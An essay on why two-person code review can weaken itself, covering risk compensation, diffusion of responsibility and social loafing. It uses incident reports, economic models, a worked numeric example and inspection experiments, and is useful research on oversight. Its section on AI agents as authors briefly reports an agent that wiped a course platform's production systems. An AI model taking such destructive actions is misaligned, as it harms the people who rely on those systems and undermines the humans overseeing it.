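# Risk compensation and diffusion of responsibility between the author and the approver of a change

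## Authors, approvers and the two effects

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to software, usually before it becomes part of the product. Many organisations release a change only after a second person has approved it. The reasoning is that two people are less likely than one to miss a fault, but this assumes that each checks about as carefully as they would alone. That assumption may not hold, because an author who knows that a reviewer will follow may test less, and a reviewer who assumes that the author has tested may read less closely.

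The doubt is based on two ideas from economics and psychology. Risk compensation means taking less care because a safeguard makes carelessness seem less risky. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible for an outcome because others share the duty.

The author is the person or machine that writes a change. The approver is a second person whose consent the change needs, and many organisations call them the "reviewer". The two usually interact through a pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting review and merging, shown as a comparison of old and new code. A fault that both let through is called an escape.

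### One change, from writing to release

The code review chapter of Google's book on software engineering describes a typical routine. The author uploads a snapshot of the change with a description, and a tool displays the "diff", the lines that differ from the existing code. Automated checks run first and can reject the change. Reviewers then comment and the author revises, which may take several rounds. At the end a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and the author may commit it. Google also wants approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone qualified in the programming language, but one person often fills all these roles, and most changes have exactly one reviewer.

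In an invented example, a shop keeps one database table of customers and another of orders. A developer wants the database to enforce the rule that every order belongs to a customer, so she writes a migration, a script that alters the structure or contents of a live database. The rule can't be added while any existing order breaks it, so her script first deletes all orders that have no matching customer, which she takes to be leftovers from old tests. The automated tests run the script on a small database of a dozen orders and pass, because every order there has a matching customer. In production, the script will delete tens of thousands of real orders from shoppers who checked out as guests and never had a customer record.

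If the author has access to production, she could find this out in a minute with a query that counts the rows the migration would delete. If not, she can rehearse the migration on a recent copy of the data or ask a colleague with access to run the count. She also knows that "leftovers from old tests" was a guess, and nothing in the code shows that.

The approver sees a web page with a description, some twenty new lines and a sign that the tests passed. He does not see the orders table or a running system. Deleting stray rows before adding such a rule is ordinary, so the text gives him little reason to stop. He could ask how many rows the script will delete, or fetch the code and try it, but the usual process requires neither. The two-party review rule in SLSA's *Source*, a published standard for securing how organisations produce software, requires two trusted persons to agree to a change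 and the reviewer to have a clear display of its result, but it does not require anyone to run anything.

*Post mortem on Linear incident from Jan 24th, 2024* (Lallo, 2024) describes a closely similar incident at Linear, which makes project-tracking software. Engineers wanted to empty some new tables that no customer used yet. They chose a command with a "cascade" option, expecting it to remove only the test rows that pointed to those tables. The option empties every table that refers to the one named, so the command deleted customers' comments, notifications and document descriptions from the production database. The change's author had tested it locally, where cached data hid the loss, and several engineers had reviewed it. Linear's automated warnings covered some dangerous migrations, such as large indexing operations, but did not stop this one.

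An approval certifies different things in different organisations. At Google it means that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* is more exact, because kernel developers use separate tags for separate acts. "Tested-by" records that the named person successfully tested the patch in some environment. "Reviewed-by" records a technical judgement that the patch is worthwhile and free of known serious problems, but the reviewer expressly declines to guarantee that it will work. The software company Matter Labs states in its internal policy, *Code Reviews*, that it does not expect reviewers to find bugs, since it has tests for that, and that the burden of proof is on the author. A copy of Google's reviewer guide that Advinans hosts online says that developers should mostly have tested their changes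 well enough before review, but that reviewers should still think about unusual cases.

So an approver who assumes that the author has tested the change is often following the organization's rules. An author or manager would be making a mistake if they took that approval as evidence that someone had run the migration against real data.

### Car safety, bystanders and ropes

The standard example of risk compensation is car safety regulation. In the 1960s the United States government made seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and several other features compulsory (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. By his figures, extra deaths among people outside the car offset the lives saved inside it.

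Other researchers disputed the size of the effect. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which belts and design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. Similarly, in code review, authors may well take less care when a reviewer follows, but the reviewer may still catch far more mistakes than the reduced care adds.

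*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Students at New York University each sat alone in a room for a group discussion over an intercom and heard another participant, actually a tape recording, suffer what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Among students who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% reported the emergency before the recording cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed that one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed that four were. Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share both the duty to act and the blame for not acting, and that a bystander who cannot observe the others may assume that one of them is already dealing with the emergency.

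Students in the larger groups of that experiment said that the presence of others had made no difference to what they did, which suggests that asking authors and approvers whether they rely on each other may not reveal much. Another result gives less reason to worry about diffusion of responsibility in review. Going from one listener to two is the step most like adding an approver, and it did not reliably change how quickly people responded. Darley and Latané calculated that the victim was about as likely to get help from two bystanders as from one.

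A third idea, social loafing, is often discussed with these two. It means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer (Schimmel and Daniel, *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*), had men pull on a rope singly and in groups and published his results in 1913. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one man pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three together with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg, less than four times what one could do. Some of that shortfall comes from people pulling at slightly different moments. To isolate the rest, Alan Ingham and colleagues blindfolded people in 1974 and let them believe that others were pulling too, though each pulled alone. When they believed they had one partner, they pulled at 90% of their solo strength.

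People use the three terms loosely, but they describe different things. Risk compensation can involve just one person. A developer might take more chances because the company has good backups, as a driver might because of a seat belt, and both are responding to how much harm they expect carelessness to do. Diffusion of responsibility is about duty, and it tends to determine whether anyone acts at all. In the migration example, somebody ought to check the row count, but each party can leave it to the other. Social loafing is about how hard people work at something they are already doing together, and it is more common when nobody can tell how much each person contributed.

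Review leaves room for loafing even though both names are on the record, because the checking behind them is mostly invisible. An approval looks the same whether the approver spent forty seconds or forty minutes on the migration. The distinction between loafing and risk compensation also matters for remedies. A record of who tested what should discourage loafing, but it would do little about an author who has judged, perhaps correctly, that the approver will catch most of her slips.

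### The claim in three parts

The claim that review weakens itself contains three separate statements, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

- The author slackens. Authors test less, or less well, when they know that an approver will look at the change. A researcher could give people the same task with and without a review to follow and count the faults in what they hand over.
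- The approver slackens. Approvers look less closely when they think that the author has already checked. Here the researcher would hold the change constant and vary what approvers hear about the author's testing.
- Each holds a false belief about what the other did. To test this one would ask both parties what they think the other checked, and compare the answers with what actually happened.

When the first two hold together, the result is mutual reliance, in which author and approver each do less because each counts on the other. Formal models can show when that leaves the pair worse off than one person working alone. Mutual reliance need not be harmful if the beliefs are accurate. A team might agree that authors test against production data and approvers review the design, which gives each good reason to leave the other's part alone. If the beliefs are false, some checks can be left undone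 even when nobody has reduced their effort. The developer with the migration may test as thoroughly as usual, and her colleague may read as closely as usual, while each assumes that counting rows is the other's job.

For the same reason, an escape is little evidence of how much effort people made. MIT Open Learning's *20260324 mitlearn outage* (2026) describes a change to a database query that filled the production database's storage and took a learning site down for about three hours. The team's two most senior engineers had reviewed the change carefully, and nobody had found a problem on a local machine or on the release candidate, the version that teams try out before launch. Production held much more data and carried a heavier load. "Carefully" is the team's own word, but nothing in the account suggests that either the author or the reviewers slackened. The team lacked a test system with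 data on the scale of production, and more effort spent reading the diff might not have helped.

Habituation, a decline in scrutiny as a reviewer handles more cases of the same kind, is distinct from both effects because it could occur in an inspector who worked entirely alone.

### The rival claim

Many engineers would dispute the first part of the claim and say that review makes authors more careful, because people take more care over work that someone will judge. Google's chapter describes this as a benefit of review, saying that having to send a change out makes authors "take a little extra care". They finish the missing tests and reread the whole change before a colleague sees it. Without review, many would cut corners and mean to fix things later.

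The logic of risk compensation makes the argument stronger than it first appears. Unlike a seat belt, an approver forms an opinion of the person he protects, and the author needs her colleague's good opinion in later work. His verdict usually comes within a day or so and his comments stay on record, whereas a fault in production may surface much later or never. If the author minds embarrassment in front of a colleague more than a distant failure, review gives her a stronger reason to be careful, and she would become more careful if she responded to incentives exactly as Peltzman's drivers did. Research on loafing supports the same conclusion. Latané and colleagues suggested that people would have reason to work as hard in a group as alone if others could identify and reward their individual contributions, and Schimmel and Daniel report that people loaf less when they expect to be evaluated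 separately. On this view, a developer without a reviewer has more reason to loaf, like the anonymous man on the rope.

Google presents its version of the argument as experience and gives no measurements; the evidence comes from experiments with successive checkers and from studies of code review. Even if the argument is right, it has two limits. It applies much more to the author than to the approver, because normally nobody checks the approver's review. It also predicts extra care only where the approver can see it. A developer anxious to look competent will tidy her script, write a clear description and add a test. She may still not count the guest orders, because the count won't appear in the diff unless she reports it.

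### When the author is an agent

An agent is an AI system that writes changes and runs commands on its own over several steps. When an agent is the author, the rival claim no longer applies to it, because an agent has no reputation among colleagues that a bad review could damage. Its work may still be careful, but that care will come from its training and instructions.

Any accountability must then fall on people, and there are still two of them, the approver and the operator. The operator sets the agent to work and submits or sponsors the change it writes. Some operators have admitted to relying heavily on the agent. One whose agent wiped a course platform's production systems wrote, in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he had been "overly reliant" on it.

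Suppose the shop's developer had asked an agent for the rule about orders and customers. The agent writes the migration, runs the tests and reports that they pass. She glances at the result and opens a pull request, expecting the approver to examine it properly, while the approver sees a colleague's name on the request and assumes that she has tried it out. A developer who writes a deletion by hand also at least knows that the script deletes something, whereas the operator of an agent may not.

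Existing rules for review do not settle who should test. Under SLSA's standard, the person who uploads a change can count as one of the two who must agree to it. If an operator uploads an agent's work unread, the change can therefore be recorded as agreed to by two people when at most one has read it. The standard also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as an import bot or a tool for updating dependencies, from review, but only if no one person can alter its identity or code. Google requires review of machine-generated changes, but it encourages reviewers to comment only on problems specific to their own code, because other people have already reviewed the process that generates the changes. That makes sense for a tool that applies one known edit in hundreds of places, but it is doubtful for an agent, whose next change may have nothing in common with its last.

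An organisation might respond by openly treating the agent as careless and the human approver as the real safeguard. The approver could then no longer assume that the author had tested the change, and he ought to look harder. But the organisation would also be telling the operator that someone else is responsible for safety, which gives her a better excuse for skipping the row count than a human author ever had. And the approver may simply trust the operator as he used to trust the author.

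## What models of shared care predict

Suppose an author finds 70% of the faults in her changes, and an approver finds 70% of the faults in whatever he reads. Out of every 100 faults, she leaves 30, he catches 21 of those, and 9 reach production. A third checker of the same quality would reduce the 9 to about 3. In a paper that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes, the political scientist Martin Landau stated the general principle that each added check divides the remaining failures by a constant factor, so high reliability need not be very expensive.

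The calculation assumes that both people keep catching 70% of faults once each knows about the other. It also assumes that their misses are unrelated, which is doubtful when both look at the same material. Suppose that 20 of the 100 faults don't show in the diff, like the guest orders in the shop's migration, and that each person working alone still catches 70 by finding seven-eighths of the other 80. Then about 21 faults get past the pair instead of 9, even though neither person has become less careful.

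### How redundancy backfires

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, analysed three ways in which extra safeguards can fail to add safety: common-mode error, in which one cause defeats every safeguard at once; shirking, which covers both diffusion of responsibility and social loafing; and overcompensation, his term for risk compensation. He was writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to post more guards at American nuclear plants. He also remarks that leaders need to be seen doing something after a disaster, and an extra approval step is easy to announce after an outage.

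In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman recalls a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so a single accident cut them all. He illustrates overcompensation with people who run a machine past its first limit because they know a second detector will stop it. His example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the large number of reviewers helped the mistake go unnoticed. He offers no evidence for that, and even careful reviewers could have missed the error if they had all relied on the same drawings.

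Norman adds the problem of dedicated workers who bypass a safeguard because it gets in the way of their job, for example by propping open a locked door. In code review, the equivalent would be an approver who accepts a change without reading it so that a colleague can meet a deadline.

### When one person's care replaces another's

The approver's care can make the author's unnecessary, depending on how the two combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) compared three cases, with teams of programmers and system administrators in mind. In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort. In the weakest-link case, it depends on whoever does least, as the defence of a city may depend on the lowest point of its wall. In the best-shot case, it depends only on the largest effort.

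In the total-effort case, each person has a level of effort beyond which more is not worth the trouble, and does nothing if someone else already supplies that much. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own effort, the person who gains most relative to the burden of the effort does all the work and everyone else free rides. Adding more people of the same kind does not change reliability. The best-shot case has the same outcome. In the weakest-link case, neither person gains by free riding, because any effort below the other person's lowers the result. Effort above it is wasted, so each matches the other, at most up to the level that the less motivated of them wants.

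Both patterns occur in review. Either party could spot a misspelt column name in the migration, so one person's reading can replace the other's. If the team has agreed that the author tests against production data and the approver judges the design, a safe release needs both, and the author has no reason to skip her part just because the approver is thorough. Free riding is therefore mainly a danger when checks overlap, which is also the case the 91% calculation describes.

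Varian assumed that each further unit of effort is equally burdensome. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, assumed that extra care becomes steadily more burdensome, so people cut back without stopping altogether. In Cheng's model, several team members watch a system independently, and each suffers the full punishment if an error gets past them all. Each new member makes anyone's own vigilance less likely to matter, so everyone misses more errors. The larger team is safer only if a 1% rise in a member's chance of missing an error reduces the burden of a little extra vigilance by more than 1%. In that case, people relax only slightly before further relaxation stops being worthwhile. Otherwise, they relax so much that the team would have been safer without the newcomer.

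### A worked example

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. The author removes a fault with chance a before handing over the change, and the approver catches a remaining fault with chance r. The share of faults that get past both is (1 − a)(1 − r). Each person's loss is k times that share, where k is how much an escaped fault would hurt them, plus half the square of their own effort.

Extra care by the author helps her only with faults that the approver would have missed. Each additional unit of care brings her a benefit of k(1 − r) and a burden of a, so she stops at a = k(1 − r). The approver chooses his effort without seeing hers and stops at r = k(1 − a). These formulas reflect the causes of low effort in groups that Shepperd (1993) identified in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*: people see no value in contributing, see no link between their contribution and the outcome,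 or find contributing too burdensome. A low k corresponds to the lack of value, and a very careful partner weakens the link to the outcome.

At k = 0.8, an author with no approver sets her care at 0.8 and lets 20% of faults through. If an approver joined her and both stayed as careful as they would be alone, only 4% would escape. But each has reason to take less care because the other is also checking. They each settle at 0.44, and 31% of faults escape, more than the author lets through alone.

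This reversal happens only with people who would be fairly careful on their own. The pair lets through 1/(1 + k)² of all faults and the lone author 1 − k, so the pair does worse only when k exceeds about 0.62. An author with k = 0.4 would let 60% through alone but 51% with an approver of the same kind. This agrees with Cheng's condition. Under assumptions about effort like these, the condition implies that extra people make the team safer only while each member misses more than half of the faults. At k = 0.8, a third person would reduce the share of faults let through from 31% to 28%, but the team would need eight people to do better than a lone author.

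| Situation | Care each person takes | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, k = 0.8 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Two people, each as careful as if alone | 0.80 | 4% |
| Two people who adjust to each other | 0.44 | 31% |
| Two people who adjust, with k halved to 0.4 | 0.29 | 51% |
| Two people, k = 0.8, each believing that the other catches 80% | 0.16 | 71% |

Risk compensation is the fall in care from 0.80 to 0.44. It occurs even though both people mind an escaped fault as much as before and judge each other's care correctly. Diffusion of responsibility lowers k, which is how much each person minds an escape. If sharing the duty makes each of them feel half as much to blame, k drops to 0.4 and 51% of faults escape.

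In the false-belief case, k is still 0.8, but the author and the approver each believe the other is as careful as someone working alone. Each therefore sees little left to do, and 71% of faults get through. This is the worst result in the table, but it may be the easiest to improve, because telling each person how careful the other actually is would reduce it to 31% without changing anyone's motives.

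A pair that misses seven faults in ten may not notice if faults are rare or surface months later, because neither person gets much to learn from. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, similarly argued that a person's performance in a system with back-ups depends on how reliable he believes the other parts are. Experiments in which two people check in turn have tested this.

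### A careless agent as author

Suppose an agent writes the change and its care is fixed at 0.1, so that it removes one fault in ten whatever the approver does. A lone approver with k = 0.8 sets his effort at 0.72, and 25% of faults escape. Two people let through 31%, even though the human author is much more careful than the agent. An approver who follows a careful author spends part of his effort looking for faults that she has already removed. The same effort finds more faults after a careless agent, so he has reason to put in more, and this is the argument for presuming that agents are careless.

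Adding an operator removes most of the benefit. If the operator and approver both check the agent's work and rely on each other, each settles at 0.42 and 30% of faults escape. If each also wrongly believes the other catches 80%, they work at 0.14 and 66% escape. Zanardelli (2025) observes in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* that decision-makers often assume a layer of human oversight is a "safe harbor". An operator who sees the approver this way already holds one of the two false beliefs.

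Making the agent more careful can at first let more faults escape. If the agent removed no faults, a lone approver would work at an effort of 0.8 and 20% of faults would escape. As the agent improves, the approver relaxes, and the escape rate rises to a peak of about 31% when the agent removes 30–40% of faults. The rate would return to 20% only when the agent removed 75% of them.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found a related problem in paying people to check AI output. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps its human checkers engaged. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved more generally that if a firm pays people only by the accuracy of the final output, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as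 the AI's errors become rarer. With a simple payment for each correct output, halving the error rate roughly doubles the minimum payment.

Their remedy is to plant tasks in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong and to pay a bonus for each one corrected. Effort then depends on how common the planted errors are and how large the bonus is, rather than on how good the AI is. In code review, someone would have to slip faulty changes into the approver's queue and make sure that none went live. The scheme might fail if approvers learned to recognise the planted changes.

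An approver who distrusts the agent may still not read its work closely. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a rational person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out himself. The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. He accepts the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least his own minus the fraction of the stakes he would give up to avoid the effort. Suppose an approver would be right 90% of the time and the agent 75%. If he would give up a fifth of the stakes to avoid the effort, his threshold is 70%, so he accepts the agent's work even though he knows he could do better.

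A limit on reviewing time raises that cost and can cancel the extra care. If the approver has time for only the 0.44 that he used to give to human authors' changes, half of all faults escape. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows how a queue creates such a limit. A team has a fixed amount of attention, so every minute spent on one AI draft delays the rest. The best policy is to examine a draft only if its suspected risk of error exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the loss from holding up the queue, divided by the product of the loss from an escaped error and the speed at which review finds errors. Above the threshold, review time rises with suspected risk.

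In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common. Each one needs more checking and causes more repair work, so the queue grows and the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. By their formula, a draft with an even chance of containing an error would get about 46 minutes of review before the shift and about 13 minutes after it. They chose these figures and did not measure them, but the drop in review time matters for people who approve agents' work, because each risky draft gets less attention while being as risky as before. Agents that produce changes faster than people can read them would also reduce the attention each draft gets.

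Making changes easier to check counteracts the tendency of author and approver to rely on each other's care. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with AI output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of an error stood out. A tool could do both by printing the number of rows a migration would delete next to the migration itself.

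### Who pays, who sees and who is judged

Each person in the worked example bears the whole loss, as does every member of Cheng's team. If an organisation instead split a loss of 0.8 equally between author and approver, each would have a k of 0.4 and 51% of faults would escape. If it put the whole loss on the author, the approver would do nothing, the author would work as if alone, and 20% of faults would escape.

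*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) recounts the general result, which the economist Bengt Holmström gave in 1982. When effort is hidden and a team divides all of a shared result among its members, generally no division will get everyone to work as hard as the team would want. Varian recommends fining whoever can prevent failure most easily, by the amount of the others' losses. For the shop's migration, that person is the author, or the operator if an agent wrote it, because either could count the rows in a minute. In the weakest-link case, he favours a negligence rule, under which people pay only if they fell below a set standard of care. To apply this rule, an organisation would need to know who had checked what.

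Effort is hidden in the worked example, and revealing it does not always help. Varian showed that when the second person can see what the first has done, the first can deliberately do nothing and leave the work to the second. In his total-effort case, reliability then stays the same or falls. In the worked example, the effect depends on k. At k = 0.8 the author does nothing, the approver sees this and works at 0.8, and escapes fall from 31% to 20%. At k = 0.4 escapes rise from 51% to 57%. Both calculations assume the approver cannot send the change back, which a real approver might do if he could see that nobody had counted the rows.

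In these formulas, the author takes care only because an escape would harm her. The rival claim is that people also take more care over work that a colleague will judge, and even a small effect of this kind is enough to overturn the result. Suppose that at k = 0.8 each unit of care earns the author 0.11 in her colleague's good opinion. She raises her care from 0.44 to 0.75, the approver relaxes to 0.20, and escapes fall to 20%, the same as for an author working alone. Any larger reward makes the pair better than one person. With a human author, the pair could therefore do better or worse than one person, depending on how strong the reputational reward is, which only measurement can show.

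### Conditions for risk compensation

In a lecture published in 2000, the road-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions for predicting whether people will compensate for a safety measure. His rules of thumb, as set out by the Flemish road-safety research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), are that people will not compensate if they don't notice the measure (visibility), if it doesn't change how they perform, feel or judge risk (effect), if they have nothing to gain by behaving differently (motivation), or if others tightly restrict their freedom to do so (control).

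An author who can't release a change without a reviewer's approval certainly notices the safeguard, and it affects her judgement of risk as long as she thinks that reviewers catch mistakes. Her motives are mixed, because testing less saves time but a colleague will see some of the consequences. She is free to skip some checks, such as counting the rows, but not the automated tests. If she does compensate, she will probably put less effort into private checks like counting the rows, and a researcher who looked only at failed automated tests would see no change.

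The Flemish centre also lists factors from the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik. One is that people compensate more for measures that make accidents less likely, such as antilock brakes, than for measures that make injuries less severe, such as airbags. An approver stops faults before release, while a backup limits the damage from faults that get through, so by this reasoning authors would compensate more for review than for good backups.

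Compensation on the roads has often been partial. According to the Flemish review, Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain's seat belt law of 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They were cautious about what caused those rises. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* reports, in its literature review, that studies of other devices, including bicycle helmets, have given mixed results. Compared with these findings, the full reversal in the worked example, where adding a safeguard leaves people worse off overall, would be an unusually strong effect.

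One experiment casts doubt on the visibility condition. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave people an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet wearers scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although they thought the helmet was just a mount and it could not have protected them from anything in the study. If the same happens at work, an author could become less careful because her surroundings feel safe, without estimating what the reviewer will catch.

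## Laboratory experiments with two checkers in turn

Psychologists have tested some of these predictions by having two people inspect the same material one after the other. The first person stands in for the author and the second for the approver, and they compare each with someone who does the whole job alone. The most useful experiments record effort, such as time spent or area searched, as well as faults found, because missed faults alone are weak evidence that a checker tried less hard.

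### Searching for rare targets

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two such experiments at the Technical University of Berlin. The task imitated breast cancer screening. Participants searched noisy images for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and had to ignore the letter F, which stood for harmless tissue. Each image was blurred except under a small window that the participant moved, so the software could record how much of the image they examined and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E. Participants saw four images at a time. A frame around the images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36 to encourage them to hurry, but there was no time limit.

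In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone, about 20 believed they were inspecting first and about 20 believed they were inspecting second. Supposed teammates logged in together, waited for each other and occasionally saw a connection icon flash, but their computers were not linked. Cymek calculated team scores afterwards by combining the results of people from the two positions, counting a target as found if either person had marked it.

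The first experiment used a blinded check, in which second inspectors did not see what the first had marked. Both knew that only the team's combined result would count. Since nobody could tell who had missed what, Cymek expected loafing in both positions, but found none. People working alone, first inspectors and second inspectors all examined between 87% and 90% of the image area on average, and their search times did not differ significantly. Of the nine targets in each quarter of the session, people working alone found 3.6 on average, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1, and chance could explain those differences.

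The pairs did well because nobody reduced their effort. They found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two people who each independently found 40% would together find about 65%, by the same calculation that gives 91% for two checkers at 70%. The pairs also raised 3.0 false alarms over the whole session, compared with 1.6 for someone working alone.

In the second, nonblinded experiment, first inspectors knew that their partners would see their marks. Second inspectors saw red squares supposedly left by a partner but actually placed by a script. For the first three quarters of the session, the script marked every target and nothing else. In the last quarter, it marked nothing, as if a reliable partner had become tired or distracted.

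| Nonblinded experiment | Alone | First position | Second position | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Share of image area examined | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors, a statistically significant difference. This is not clear evidence of loafing, because second inspectors spent only 8% less time than people working alone, which was not significant. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors came from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072, against the usual threshold of 0.05), but it is in the direction the rival claim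 predicts, since first inspectors expected a colleague to see their work.

The groups did not differ significantly in the area they examined or in the number of targets each person found. Pairs again found significantly more targets than people working alone, 67% against 36% in the last quarter. Second inspectors raised significantly fewer false alarms than either other group.

The last quarter comes closest to the worst case for an approver, in which an author he has learned to trust makes a mistake. By then the second inspectors had seen 240 images with a partner who never missed a target. They still found 34% of the unmarked targets, about as many as people working alone. They also examined slightly more of each image than before, which Cymek suggests was probably because they noticed the partner's misses. There was no sharp decline, but with 19 people in each group and nine targets to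 find, a moderate one could have gone unnoticed.

Time on the task affected search time about as much as position did. In the blinded experiment, average search time fell by about a fifth, from 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter to 6.9 in the last, and people working alone sped up too. A manager who noticed approvers getting faster over an afternoon could easily blame their reliance on authors for a change that would have happened anyway.

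### When the second checker cuts back

An earlier pair of experiments, *Sequential human redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022), produced a much larger effect. As Cymek recounts, participants ran three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including quality control. Second checkers who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked far less and detected fewer defects than people working alone. They did not put the saved effort into the parallel task for which they alone were responsible. First checkers did not cut back, and in the blinded version neither checker did. Pairs still checked more products and found more defects than one person, despite the loafing.

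Cymek favors workload as the explanation for the difference between the two studies, since people with several jobs to do may be readier to leave one of them to somebody else. The type of information passed on makes this more plausible, because it should have produced the opposite difference. In the chemical plant, the first checker's alert showed only that a product was deficient, so the second checker had to go through all the measurements again to confirm it. In the image search, a red square showed exactly where to look, which should have made it easier to glance at the marks and skip the rest. Yet second checkers cut back more in the plant. The studies differ in other ways too, and Cymek says that only an experiment with the same task under both workloads could settle whether workload is the cause.

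An approver's working conditions are closer to those in the chemical plant experiment. He usually has his own code to write, and he sees the author's description and the automated test results before reading the change.

The first checker's reliability also matters. Conte and Jacobs had people check a document for errors. According to Cymek's summary, people spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable first checker, but not when they followed a less reliable one. This fits the worked example. Conte and Jacobs also concluded that a person's position in a system with back-ups can strengthen or obscure accountability, and that accountability can increase accuracy and time spent on the task.

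Two experiments on materials testing found no slackening by either the first or the second checker. In Bertović (2016), *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, participants searched real inspection images for possible defects, measured them and entered them in a report. In the first experiment, people who believed that a second inspector would repeat their work worked as hard as people working alone.

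In the second experiment, every participant checked after someone else. Bertović told some of them that their predecessor was highly experienced and told the others only that another person had gone first. She expected the first group to relax, but they didn't. She reports in her abstract that this group performed better, while Cymek, summarizing the experiment later, reports no difference in how many defects the two groups detected. The predecessor had found only 66% of the defects, and both groups could see what the predecessor had missed. Cymek takes this to mean that seeing a partner's mistakes affected participants more than what they had heard about the partner. Bertović also points to social compensation, in which people work harder to make up for a weak partner.

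If people judge a partner mainly by the work they see, a warning that an agent is careless may stop influencing an approver who has read twenty of its changes and found nothing wrong. Bertović's participants could correct a mistaken belief within the session because the missed defects were visible on the screen, whereas an approver may not learn for months what an author or an agent missed.

### Rare faults

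The second inspectors' low number of false alarms suggests another reason why second checkers might miss things. People who search for something rare tend to overlook it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

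Trained people also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) put the same cancers into what seemed to be ordinary screening work, where 1% of cases had cancer, and into a laboratory set, where half did. Radiologists missed cancers in the screening work that they found in the laboratory set. Low motivation is an unlikely explanation, since they had more reason to be careful with what appeared to be real patients. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners, and for drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare.

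In Cymek's nonblinded experiment, the first checker left the second no faults to find for 240 images in a row. People facing rare targets typically become more reluctant to report anything, so they miss more and raise fewer false alarms. The second checkers' false alarms fit this pattern, although their detection rate did not fall noticeably. It is therefore hard to tell whether a second checker who misses more after a reliable partner is making less effort or has become more reluctant to call something a fault. An approver who has read a hundred sound changes from a careful author could miss the fault in the next one even if he spent as much time on it as on the first.

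Adding a second person does not reliably solve this problem. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that Kunar and colleagues significantly reduced misses in a laboratory mammogram task by having people work in pairs. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, and only one improved detection. That remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

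Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. The prevalence research suggests that even a fully motivated approver needs to encounter faults fairly often, which is another reason for planting errors besides the one Yin and colleagues gave.

### Two people watching at once

The strongest loafing in this line of research occurs when two people do the same check at the same time. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) used a simulated control room in which an automated system ran a chemical process and people could verify its decisions against the raw data. People who thought a crewmate shared the job verified significantly fewer decisions than people working alone and ran a higher risk of overlooking a failure, according to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*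 (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016). But people working alone verified nearly everything, so the experiment could not show whether a pair would still do better than one person.

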